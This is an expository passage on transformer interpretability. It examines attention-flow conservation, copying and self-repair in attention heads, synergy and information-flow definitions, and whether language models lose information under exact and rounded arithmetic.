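The log barrier does make scores reproducible. Two researchers who use the same graph and the same μ will get the same scores for a sentence. Without the barrier, their scores could differ because their software searched the graph in a different order. It also means that a difference between two sentences' scores can't come from an arbitrary choice by the solver.

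Reproducible scores can still misdescribe the model. *How Does Reasoning Flow* (2026) presents FlowTracer, a method for assigning credit to tokens when training language models by reinforcement learning. The paper observes that attention violates flow conservation, so FlowTracer reweights the edges to make the flow towards the answer balance at every node. It then sends one unit forward from the question and measures how much passes through each token. This again gives a definite division, but the flow balances only because of the reweighting.

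The Shapley values of the maximum-flow game have the strongest claim to fairness in the table because they are based on payoffs that each coalition could deliver. But they divide up a capacity, since a maximum flow measures what *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) calls "how much could be routed rather than how much arrives." Two models with identical attention weights therefore get identical shares, even if token 2's value vectors are all zero in one of them.

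All of these payoffs are calculated from one run of the transformer with every token present. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky define leaving a player out as replacing it with something that can't affect the outcome, such as an embedding of zeros, but their flow calculation only blocks a node in the graph built from that run. Replacing token 2 in the transformer itself could change the attention weights, and therefore every capacity in the graph. To find out whether the prediction depends three times as much on token 1 as on token 2, we would have to replace the tokens and measure how the prediction changes.

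## What happens to conservation when many positions read the same one?

Suppose one position in a transformer holds the result of a fair coin toss, and four later positions copy it. Each copy carries 1 bit about the coin, so the four amounts sum to 4 bits. But together the four positions carry only 1 bit about the coin, just as Ben and Carla did when Ada told them both the result.

In a conserved flow, 1 unit enters the first position and 1 unit leaves it, so an even split among the four positions that read it gives each 0.25. But each of these copies is right every time, while a copy carrying a quarter of a bit would be right only about 79% of the time.

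The quarter of a bit assigned to each reader is its Shapley value, if the payoff of a group of readers is the information they jointly carry about the coin. Whichever reader joins the group first adds 1 bit and the others add nothing, so each of the four contributes 0.25 bits when averaged over all joining orders. An even split of the flow is therefore a fair division of credit for what the readers hold together, but it greatly understates what each one holds, which is the full bit.

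Conservation also fails when the copies are imperfect. If each copy is independently wrong one time in ten, it carries 0.53 bits about the original. The four amounts sum to 2.12 bits, but the four copies together carry only 0.92. That is more than one copy carries, because comparing the copies exposes most of the errors, but no number of copies can carry more than the 1 bit in the original.

### One receiver or many

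Now let all four readers pass what they hold to a single output. The output can learn at most 1 bit about the coin, however many copies reach it, because it depends on the coin only through the first position. A conserved flow gives the same limit if we measure capacities in bits. Conservation is helpful here, since it prevents us from counting four copies of a fact as four facts. (The general bound for one source and one receiver needs a proof, which comes later.)

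The limit no longer applies to the four readers' combined total if each reader is itself an output. This is normal in a text generator, where every position predicts its own next token. All four predictions can depend fully on the coin. Adding their bits gives 4, which is the number of outputs that have the result, not the amount of information about the coin. Dividing 1 unit among them gives 0.25 each, which is too low for every prediction.

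Abnar and Zuidema avoid this division by calculating a separate flow for each output. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's method sends one joint flow to all the output positions, so the division occurs again. With plain attention weights as capacities, four outputs that read the same position have to share at most 1 unit.

A theory of information flow doesn't need conservation. *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover, 2020) develops such a theory for networks of communicating nodes, with the brain as its main example. Each node computes a function of what it receives and can send the same result or different results along its outgoing edges. The theory requires only that information about a chosen message can't disappear from the whole system and later reappear, not that inflow equal outflow. This guarantees an unbroken path from where the message enters to an output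 that depends on it, and allows any number of copies along the way.

### More copies and a stronger signal

Extra copies add no bits, but they can make a signal stronger. Suppose each reader stores the coin as +1 for heads or −1 for tails in one entry of its value vector. A later head that gives each of the four copies a weight of 0.25 produces +1 or −1. If only one position held a copy and the weights stayed the same, the head would produce +0.25 or −0.25. Four heads that each put their whole weight on one copy would together add +4 or −4 to the stream. The sign shows how the coin landed in every case, so the stream carries 1 bit whether the number's size is 0.25, 1 or 4.

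The size of the number affects the prediction. A language model converts its final stream into a score for each word, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose that "heads" and "tails" are the only possible words and that our entry is the difference between their logits. After a toss of heads, an entry of +1 gives "heads" a probability of 73%, and an entry of +4 gives it 98%. If the model picks its word at random with these probabilities, the word carries 0.16 bits about the coin in the weak case and 0.87 bits in the strong one.

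So a tally of bits would count three of those four heads as zero, even though each of them moved the prediction. A tally of vector sizes would count all four equally, even though they carried the result of the same toss, so neither tally can replace the other.

### Copying in trained models

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues described the best-known copying mechanism in language models, which has two steps. For example, a model might have to predict the next word in the sequence "red kite blue jay red".

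In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the current position's stream. Position 2 then holds its own token, "kite", and the previous token, "red". Position 3 holds "blue" and the previous token, "kite", and so on.

In a later layer, an induction head operates at position 5, the second "red". Its query matches keys computed from a note of "red", so the head attends to position 2. It then copies "kite" into the stream at position 5, which raises the logit of "kite" as the next word.

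Suppose the writer chose the bird after the first "red" at random from four kinds, so the choice has 2 bits of uncertainty. After both steps, the bird's identity is present at position 2, where it entered, at position 3, where the previous-token head wrote it, and at position 5, where the induction head wrote it. If the copying is exact, each stream carries 2 bits about the choice. These amounts sum to 6 bits, but the three streams jointly carry only 2 because they all hold the same information.

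Both kinds of head exist in trained models. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, identified them in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They tested the model on repeated sequences of random tokens, as in *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022). Two heads attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and raised that token's logit. In Llama 2 7B, Ferrando and Voita counted a head as a previous-token head if more than half of its influence came from the previous token in at least 70% of cases. Over 1,000 sentences of web text, almost all such heads were by far the most important heads in their layers. The importance score measures how close a head's contribution is to the updated stream, not how many bits it carries, but the result suggests that copying from a neighbour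 is routine.

Wang and colleagues mainly studied sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one of the names. If Mary and John have gone shopping and the text continues "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". At the last position, three heads, called "name movers", attend strongly to "Mary" and write that name into the stream. To check that these heads copy names in general, they took streams at name positions, passed them through each head's value and output matrices, and converted the result into logits. The original name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

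Here, three heads copy the same name from the same position into a single residual stream. The second and third copies increase the name's logit but add no new information to the stream.

### Removing the heads that copy

Removing the three name mover heads has little effect on the prediction, even though they appear to deliver the answer. Wang and colleagues ablated them by replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences about three unrelated names. In the intact model, the logit of the correct name exceeds that of the other name by 3.56 on average, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable. Ablating the heads reduced this logit difference by only 5%.

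Other heads had begun to supply the name. The researchers picked the eight with the largest direct influence on the logits after the knockout and named them backup name movers. Four closely resembled the original name movers. The other four behaved in more varied ways, such as attending equally to both names and copying both.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the knockout in GPT-2 small on a new set of prompts. The gap fell from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11%, while the eight backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To confirm that this rise preserved the answer, the researchers removed the name movers again but held the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The gap then fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

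This kind of compensation, or self-repair, also appears in larger models. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues tested Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced one layer's attention output at a time with its output on other prompts. When they did this at middle layers, changes later in the network restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups arise from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so self-repair doesn't depend on it.

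*The Hydra Effect* removes whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads on general text, including a million tokens for the small open model Pythia-1B. They compared each head's direct contribution with the change in the output when they replaced it. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3. Many late heads in several model families showed repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token. For some tokens, removing a helpful head even improved the prediction. So we can't use a figure such as 70% to correct an ablation result for another head or prompt.

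Even damage milder than removal can trigger compensation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment on ten heads in Pythia-410M that normally retrieve the answer. Storing their weights in a deliberately crude 4-bit format reduced their direct contribution by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

### More copying or less opposition

Part of self-repair comes from heads that suppress names less, rather than from a spare copy coming into use. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small that attend to names as the name movers do but lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. Without the name movers, these two heads have less to counteract, so they subtract less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair in the Mary-and-John task to them.

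Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds 1 to a logit and a later component that responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. Removing the first component also removes the response, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. An observer would measure 0.7 of repair, although no other path has added anything to the logit.

Layer normalisation also produces some repair. The last step before the logits divides the stream by a measure of its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream usually shortens the stream, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they warn against treating the figure as precise. In GPT-2 small, the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance when Gong and colleagues held the divisor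 at its original value, so normalisation doesn't explain most of that growth.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* separates the two channels in GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family, to show how much of the repair could come from real backups. After ten retrieval heads were removed, the total repair was 0.97 logits, of which 0.46 came from suppressing heads subtracting less and 0.51 from changes in the rest of the network. With twenty or more heads removed, the rest of the network contributed at least twice as much as the suppressing heads.

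Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that repair always releases a response already present in the intact model. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers turned these neurons' signal down in steps, from its normal value through neutral to its opposite. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those moved against it. A backup that switched on only after a failure would have held steady and then risen.

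Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in seven of the ten GPT-2 small heads that their intervention could reach. But they call a unit a "counterweight" whenever its contribution rises as the signal falls, so a head that already supports the right name, and supports it more after the knockout, counts as one. The backups that Gong and colleagues measured fit this description as a group, since they contributed 0.57 before any damage and so already supported the answer. The evidence for a gradual response seems good on the true-or-false task, but it doesn't show that all repair is reduced opposition.

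Opposition between components is common in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the stream. In five of seven model families, these vectors partly cancelled, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions). GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this layer-wide pattern can't explain its backup heads.

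### What a small effect leaves open

Removing a path with a high flow can therefore change the output very little. Another position may hold a copy, or another head may bring the same content from the same position. Later components may also suppress the answer less, or normalisation may scale up what remains. A small effect therefore does not show that the path was unused before its removal.

Wang and colleagues also consider a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer, like the two parts in Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's example. Removing either one alone has no effect. If we took that as proof that the removed circuit was unused, we would conclude that nothing in the model produced the answer.

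A network of water pipes can also keep its maximum flow after losing a route that was in use. Suppose 1 unit reaches a junction with two exits to the town, each with a capacity of 1. An algorithm may send the whole unit through the first exit. If we close that exit, the unit takes the second, which was empty until then, and the maximum flow is still 1. In a transformer, however, both routes can carry the whole bit at once, and the output receives it twice.

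A flow network also includes its spare capacity from the start, whereas attention flow takes its capacities from one run of the intact model. When the name movers are removed, the heads that respond may have different attention weights and write different vectors than they did in that run. Gong and colleagues prove that activations, gradients and single ablations, measured on individual components of the intact model, can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. The same is true of attention flow if the two components have the same attention weights.

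Removing individual heads also doesn't match a flow calculated from averaged heads, because all heads in a layer share one edge from "Mary" to the last position in the attention graph. Knocking out two of GPT-2 small's twelve heads in a layer removes only their share of that edge's capacity. To test the whole edge, researchers would have to block that connection in every head of the layer, and in several layers if the model copies the name more than once.

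A small effect doesn't prove that the path was in use either, because removing an idle path gives the same result. To distinguish an idle path from one that other components replaced, researchers can remove the path and its suspected substitutes together, or hold later components at their original outputs while they remove the path. It is unclear how often such replacement matters for induction heads. Rushing and Nanda noticed informally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be subject to self-repair. But in eight models outside the GPT-2 family, Gong and colleagues explained the effects of ablation better when they added further induction heads to a circuit than when they added random ones.

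## What happens when information from several positions is combined?

When a transformer combines the contents of two positions, the two together can determine the result even though neither alone provides any information about it. Copies of a coin toss are the opposite case, since each copy carries the whole outcome.

A set of film reviews contains equal numbers of "so good", "so bad", "not good" and "not bad". The variable a is 1 if a review contains "not" and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 if it contains "bad" and 0 otherwise. A review is negative if exactly one of a and b is 1. This function is called exclusive-or and written a ⊕ b. Someone who sees only one of the two words can't guess better than chance whether the review is negative.

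### An exclusive-or in a single layer

One transformer layer can compute the verdict. Suppose a head at a third position gives each word a weight of 0.5, and one entry of each word's value vector holds its bit. The head then adds the average, (a + b)/2, to the third stream. The MLP doubles the average and computes

(a + b) − 2 · max(0, a + b − 1),

where the maximum is the MLP's usual step of setting negative numbers to zero. If a + b is 0, 1 or 2, the result is 0, 1 or 0. The MLP writes this result into a separate entry of the stream, and we assume that the prediction depends only on that entry.

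The two words carry 2 bits between them. Their average takes three values, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so it carries 1.5 bits about the pair. The missing half-bit would distinguish "not good" from "so bad", which have the same average. The average carries 0.5 bits about a alone, because an average of 0 or 1 determines a and occurs half the time, while an average of 1/2 gives no information about a. The same is true of b. The separate amounts therefore sum to 1 bit, which is less than the 1.5 bits about the pair. With copies, the separate amounts sum to more than the joint amount.

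The verdict carries 1 bit of information about the pair of words and none about either word alone, yet changing either word always reverses the verdict. So an output can depend heavily on a word and still have no mutual information with it.

If we replace the 2 in the formula with another weight k, the same layer computes other functions:

| k | Result when a + b is 0, 1, 2 | Bits about each word alone | Bits about the pair | How often changing one word changes the result |
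|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Always |
| 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | Half the time |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | Always |

The attention weights are the same in all three rows, so attention flow is also the same. After the residual step, the edge from each word to the third position has a capacity of 0.25, which is also its flow in a single layer.

Equal shares are a reasonable way to divide credit for the verdict, but they don't show whether either input would be enough or both are needed. If a group's payoff is the number of bits it carries about the verdict, the word added last always contributes the whole bit, so each word has a Shapley value of 0.5. Two copies of one coin toss also get 0.5 each, though either copy alone would be enough.

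Ablation can distinguish two copies of the same information from two words that determine the verdict only in combination. Removing one of two copies loses nothing. But if we replace a with its average value of 0.5, the formula for the verdict gives 0.5 whether b is 0 or 1, so the whole bit is lost. Replacing only b also loses the whole bit. The two losses therefore sum to 2 bits, although the output carries only 1.

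Information that several variables carry together but none carries alone is called synergy, and the verdict's single bit is entirely synergy. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses a method that divides what two sources reveal about a target into four parts: the information unique to the first source, the information unique to the second, the information both share, and the synergy.

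Information about the average is harder to divide. Each word carries 0.5 bits about it and the pair carries 1.5 bits, so synergy must exceed redundancy by 0.5 bits. If we assume that independent words share no information, the synergy is 0.5 bits. The definition in that paper gives 1 bit of synergy and 0.5 bits of redundancy, because the two words have the same statistical relation to the average and so neither has unique information under that definition. Venkatesh and colleagues noted in 2020 that the field had not agreed on a definition.

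### One link for two messages

Combining messages can also save capacity. *Network Information Flow* (Ahlswede, Cai and colleagues, 2000) studies networks where one source must send the same data to several receivers. Its best-known example, the butterfly network, has two receivers, and every link carries one bit per round. The source sends a bit x to a left node, which passes it to receiver 1, and a bit y to a right node, which passes it to receiver 2. Both nodes also send their bits to a middle node, whose single outgoing link leads to a junction that serves both receivers.

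If the middle node forwards y, receiver 1 gets both bits but receiver 2 only gets y twice. If it forwards x, receiver 1 misses y instead. If it sends x ⊕ y, receiver 1 combines this with x to recover y, and receiver 2 combines it with y to recover x. Both receivers then get 2 bits per round, which is the maximum flow to each of them considered separately.

An exercise from TU Berlin gives the rate without coding as 1 bit per round. That is correct if each round must be handled separately, but over two rounds plain forwarding can deliver three bits to both receivers, or 1.5 bits per round. The source sends bits p and q to the left node and q and r to the right node, and the shared link carries p and r.

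No forwarding scheme can do better. Suppose k bits reach both receivers in n rounds. At most n of them cross the shared link, so the source must send at least k − n of them down both of its own links. It therefore sends at least 2k − n bits in total. Its two links carry at most 2n, so k can't exceed 1.5n.

Ahlswede and colleagues give another example with three intermediate nodes and three receivers, where each receiver reads from a different pair of nodes. The source can send x, y and x ⊕ y to the three nodes, and any two of these reveal both bits. If every link carries 2 bits, coding delivers 4 bits to every receiver. Forwarding without coding delivers only 3, because each bit must be at two of the three nodes to reach every receiver, and the source's three links carry only 6 bits in total.

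Ahlswede and colleagues point out that we can treat bits as physical objects and simply route them when there is a single receiver. They conclude that when there are several, it is generally not optimal to treat information as a "fluid" that nodes can only route or replicate. So letting each node copy what it receives is not enough to fix the flow picture.

The butterfly network also shows that a message can be missing from each signal separately but recoverable from them together. Receiver 1 gets only x and x ⊕ y. If x and y are independent fair bits, neither signal alone carries any information about y, but receiver 1 can recover y by combining them.

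### Following a message through an exclusive-or

Venkatesh and colleagues designed their theory of information flow to handle this difficulty. They needed a test for whether information about a chosen message M flows along a given edge at a given time step. The test also had to ensure that this information can't vanish from every edge and later reappear, where a node's memory counts as an edge from the node to itself. They tried three simple tests and found that each one fails on some network.

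The simplest test for whether an edge carries information about a message M is whether the edge's signal depends on M. Suppose node A holds M, a fair bit, and node C generates an independent fair bit Z and gives A a copy. A then sends M ⊕ Z to node B while C sends Z, and B combines the two to recover M. Neither signal on its own depends on M, so the test detects no information about M on either edge, even though B recovers it. Cryptographers use this method to protect a message from an eavesdropper who can read only one of the signals.

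We could also count an edge if its signal depends on M once we know the signal on one other edge. This works for A and C, since M ⊕ Z reveals M to anyone who knows Z. It fails when three edges carry M ⊕ Z₁ ⊕ Z₂, Z₁ and Z₂, where Z₁ and Z₂ are random bits, because any two of these signals together are independent of M.

Conditioning on all the other edges at once fails for a different reason. Suppose M ⊕ Z reaches B along two edges, and C both sends Z and keeps it in memory. Every signal then has a duplicate, so no edge adds information once the others are known, and conditioning misses the synergy between M ⊕ Z and Z.

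The final definition allows any subset. Information about M flows on an edge E if there is some set S of other edges at the same step, possibly empty, for which

I(M; X_E | X_S) > 0.

Here X_E is the signal on the edge and X_S is the set of signals on the edges in S. The expression is a conditional mutual information, the number of bits by which X_E reduces the uncertainty about M for someone who already knows X_S. In the network with duplicates, we can put Z in S and leave out the second M ⊕ Z.

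Under this definition M can't vanish and reappear, because of the way mutual information breaks down into steps. With three edges,

I(M; X₁, X₂, X₃) = I(M; X₁) + I(M; X₂ | X₁) + I(M; X₃ | X₁, X₂).

If no edge passes the test, all three terms are zero, so the edges together contain no information about M. Everything later in the network depends on M only through these edges, so by the data processing inequality it contains no information about M either.

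We can prove in a similar way that an unbroken path exists. Suppose no chain of edges carrying information about M led from the places where M entered to some node. Then we could draw a cut between the entry points and that node, crossed only by edges without this information. The nodes just beyond the cut would receive no information about M and could pass none on, so that node's output could not depend on M.

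In the butterfly network, this analysis finds that x reaches receiver 1 by two paths, one direct and one through the shared link. It finds that y reaches receiver 1 only through the shared link, even though the signal on that link is statistically independent of y.

### Flow that starts from nowhere

Under this definition, the edge from C carries information flow about M, even though C generated Z at random and never received anything related to M. Venkatesh and colleagues call such a node an orphan. They defend the result by pointing out that Z and M ⊕ Z are statistically alike. Each is a uniformly random bit that is independent of M, and their exclusive-or is M, so a measure based only on observed signals can't count one and leave out the other.

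Orphans don't create information, because all the edges at one step together never contain more information about M than all the edges at the previous step. But flow on individual edges can begin at an orphan or end at a node that doesn't use what it receives. Venkatesh and colleagues write that there is no "law of conservation" for this kind of flow, and that the max-flow min-cut theorem does not directly apply to it.

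The same effect occurs in the film-review model. Take the first word as the message, and suppose that the second word's position never attends to the first. Before the third position computes the verdict, the second word's stream carries no flow about the first word. Afterwards it does, because the second word and the verdict together reveal the first. A diagram of the flow would include the stream above "good", and a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model had moved "not" there.

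### What it takes to use the definition

Checking one edge can mean testing every subset of the others. For a fully connected network, Venkatesh and colleagues consider this prohibitive beyond about five or six nodes. If we treat each residual stream in a transformer as one signal, a text of 30 tokens has 29 other streams at each layer, which form over 500 million subsets. Each test can also give a false alarm, and so many tests could make every stream appear to carry the message unless the threshold is strict. A stricter threshold, however, would miss weak flows.

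Which edges carry flow also depends on the message we choose. Venkatesh and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes the Fourier transform of four numbers, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. When the message selects between two particular inputs, only some edges carry flow. A different pair gives a different set of edges, and if the input can be any four numbers, every edge carries flow.

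The amounts of information change with the mix of inputs, even when the model, its attention weights and the message stay the same. Suppose "not" appears in only one film review in ten, while "good" and "bad" remain equally common. The verdict now matches the second word nine times in ten, so it carries 0.53 bits about that word instead of none. It still carries no information about the first word.

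The path guarantee does not cover some natural messages. The theory assumes that the message enters at the start and that each input node combines it only with its own independent noise. The film-review verdict doesn't meet these assumptions, because neither word depends on the verdict alone and the two words are not independent once we know it. Taking the pair of words as the message does satisfy the assumptions, but then the analysis no longer separates what each word contributes.

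Finally, the definition relies on observation alone. *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples of how it can mislead someone who wants to change a network. A neuron can carry plenty of information about a message while all its outgoing weights are zero, so removing it has no effect. Conversely, a neuron unrelated to the message can act as a gate that determines whether the message gets through. The gate carries no flow about the message, but removing it changes how the output depends on the message. Attention can contain such gates, because the token that determines where a head attends need not hold any information about what the head copies from there.

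### Tests on small networks

The same paper tested how well flow predicts the effect of an intervention in small feed-forward networks, not transformers. To compare edges, the researchers needed to measure how much flow each edge had, not just whether it had any. They took the largest conditional mutual information over all subsets of the other neurons in the layer and multiplied it by the size of the edge's weight, a step they call heuristic.

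Researchers trained one set of networks to predict from US census data whether a person had a high income. They had skewed the data so that men more often had high incomes, and they measured the flow of information about sex and about income separately. In a network with one hidden layer of three neurons, cutting an edge with more flow about sex tended to make the output depend less on sex, though the relation was loose. On artificial data, weakening the neurons or edges with the most unwanted flow relative to useful flow reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 2 points.

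For these networks, the researchers estimated flow values by training classifiers to predict sex or income from the neurons' activity. They converted the classifiers' accuracy into bits, which gives a lower bound on the information present. They then estimated conditional mutual information as the difference between two lower bounds, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

The relation between flow and effect was much weaker in a network with five hidden layers of six neurons each, trained to classify images of handwritten digits. A straight line fitted the data very poorly, and the correlations were low. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that cutting a single edge rarely matters much in a network of that size. Even the original transformer's MLPs are far wider, so these results give little reason to expect flow on a single edge to predict the effect of cutting it in a language model.

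### Synergy between attention heads

Studies of synergy in language models have used measures that are easier to calculate. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) recorded the activity of attention heads in several models, including Gemma 3 4B, on prompts from six categories of cognitive task. It measured synergy and redundancy for every pair of heads, then ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar score to choose which heads to ablate.

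*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reviews this kind of work and explains that researchers examine pairs of heads because a full decomposition over all heads is intractable. It reports that ablating synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks more than ablating redundant ones, which suggests that the ranking identifies something the models rely on.

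The scores don't show that the models combine those heads' outputs as in an exclusive-or. They describe how the joint activity of two heads at one step relates to their activity at the next, without tracking a chosen message such as the verdict on a review. The overview describes each head's activity as a single number per token, the length of its output vector. If an attention head writes +1 when a coin lands heads and −1 when it lands tails, its output has the same length either way, so this measure would miss the result of the toss. A measure limited to pairs also can't detect that M ⊕ Z₁ ⊕ Z₂, Z₁ and Z₂ together reveal M.

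*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) used an approximation to examine attention heads in groups of three. Every triple it calculated came out as redundant in all three models it covered, which included GPT-2 and BERT. These heads were in early layers. Later heads might behave differently, because they can read what earlier layers have already combined.

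## Does a transformer lose information, and can it gain any?

The verdict on a film review carries 1 bit, while the two words behind it carry 2, so a stream that kept only the verdict would have lost a bit. Whether a trained transformer loses information depends on what we count. In exact arithmetic, the stream at the last position almost certainly determines every word of the prompt, but with the rounded numbers that computers store, it sometimes doesn't. If we count only the information a simple decoder could read from the stream, the amount can rise as well as fall.

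### Exact arithmetic

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs, so the output determines the input. Many parts of a transformer, such as the averaging head that can't distinguish "not good" from "so bad", are not injective. But a model receives only sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary, not arbitrary vectors. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that for decoder-only models, the map from prompts to the final stream at the last token is almost surely injective.

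The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final streams as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strict kind of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve has no area within a plane. One setting of the weights that separates the prompts is enough to rule out its being zero everywhere. If the prompts end differently, the last stream can keep its own token and position. If they differ earlier, one head can attend almost entirely to the first mismatch and copy the token there. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of merging the two prompts. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the probability of merging any pair is also zero.

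The probability of a collision stays at zero after any finite number of training steps, because gradient descent, the usual training update, can't squeeze a region of weight settings that has volume into a set that has none. Nikolaou and colleagues prove this for step sizes between 0 and 1.

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, a continuous random initialisation and smooth activation functions in the MLP. Deliberately chosen weights can break injectivity, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the argument to each layer separately and notes that it does not cover clipped or low-precision training updates.

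Whether a transformer loses information also depends on how it encodes position. The proof separates prompts of different lengths by the position vectors added to their tokens, but Llama, Gemma and many other current models add no such vectors and use position only when they compute attention scores. If a prompt consists of one repeated token, every position then has the same value vector, and any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. A prompt of one "ha" and a prompt of three would therefore have the same stream at their last token in every layer. Many of these models add a special token at the start of each text, so the streams are no longer exactly equal.

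Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions on ordinary text. They compared the last-token streams of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and counted two streams as colliding if they were less than 10⁻⁶ apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They also took the ten prompts with the closest streams and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. For Gemma 3 1B, this gave over 343 billion more pairs, none of which collided.

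Nikolaou and colleagues then used injectivity to recover prompts. The first stream depends only on the first token, so their algorithm, SIPIT, tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that stream. It then does the same for the second token, and so on. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 small without error, taking 28 seconds each on average. SIPIT needs the streams at every position. The last stream alone also determines the prompt in principle, but they leave an efficient way of recovering the prompt from it to future work.

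### The whole text in every later stream

Each position in a decoder sees exactly the text up to that point, so the theorem applies to every position, not only the last.

Suppose a text has ten tokens, each chosen independently from four equally likely options, so the text carries 20 bits. The first stream determines one token and holds 2 bits, the second determines two tokens and holds 4 bits, and the tenth holds all 20. The ten amounts sum to 110 bits. All ten streams hold the first token's full 2 bits, whereas a conserved flow split evenly would give each stream 0.2 bits.

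Each position has access to all the text up to and including its own token, so the positions don't divide the text into separate shares. A single stream gains bits by attending to other positions, but by the data processing inequality, the ten streams together can't carry more than the 20 bits in the text, so the network as a whole never gains any.

We also learn very little about what a model relies on by counting bits in exact arithmetic. A head that gives a token a weight of 0.0001 leaves a trace of it, which is enough to identify the token with unlimited digits. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails to find something in a stream, "it is not because the information is missing". This seems right for exact numbers, but it doesn't follow that a later layer could find the information.

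### Rounded numbers

Many language models compute in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps eight significant binary digits, or between two and three decimal digits. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over a start token with value 0 and a row of n ones, each with value 1. Its output is n/(n + 1), which is 0.98039 for 50 ones and 0.98077 for 51. Between 0.5 and 1, bf16 has steps of 1/256, so both outputs round to 0.98047. A later layer that receives only this number gets the same input in both cases. For any row of more than 511 ones, the output rounds to exactly 1.

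Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* that whole streams can converge this way. They compared a prompt with a copy that repeats the last token once. As the prompt grows, the extra token changes the attention weights less and less, so the two final streams become arbitrarily close. The proof assumes that the effect of position on attention fades with distance.

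They measured the effect by asking Gemma 7B to count the ones in a row of ones, with and without one extra digit. At a length of around 50, the difference between the final streams was already near the limit of the number format's precision. The streams also drew closer with random digits, but more slowly. In a similar copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the streams well apart.

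Barbero and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a long row of ones that ended in a zero. At about 300 digits, the model began to answer "one". This is weaker evidence of lost information, because they saw only the model's answers. The zero's position still had its own stream, which started from the zero's embedding. A hint to check carefully also improved the answers considerably. So the model probably still contained the information about the zero but passed too little of it to the answer.

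None of this contradicts the collision tests, because streams can converge without ever becoming equal in exact arithmetic, and the tests used ordinary text and code, not long rows of one digit. A later paper, *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), proves that if a prompt ends in a run of one token, its last stream converges to the stream of that token alone as the run grows, whatever came before it. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Barbero and colleagues had covered only a repeated last token, and proves a continuity result for decoders. Continuity is harder to prove for decoders than for encoders because, under the mask, a change to the first token can still have a large effect on the next few.

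Von Strauss tested Llama 3 and Qwen models on prompts from film reviews and web pages. He found no collisions at the models' normal precision or when he rounded the streams to 8 bits per number. At 4 bits a few prompts collided, mostly in deeper layers. For the hardest pairs, the separation per differing token also shrank as prompts grew longer. Nikolaou and colleagues had found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the model's weights, and a model with rounded weights can still compute finely graded streams. Rounding the streams themselves can make two different streams identical.

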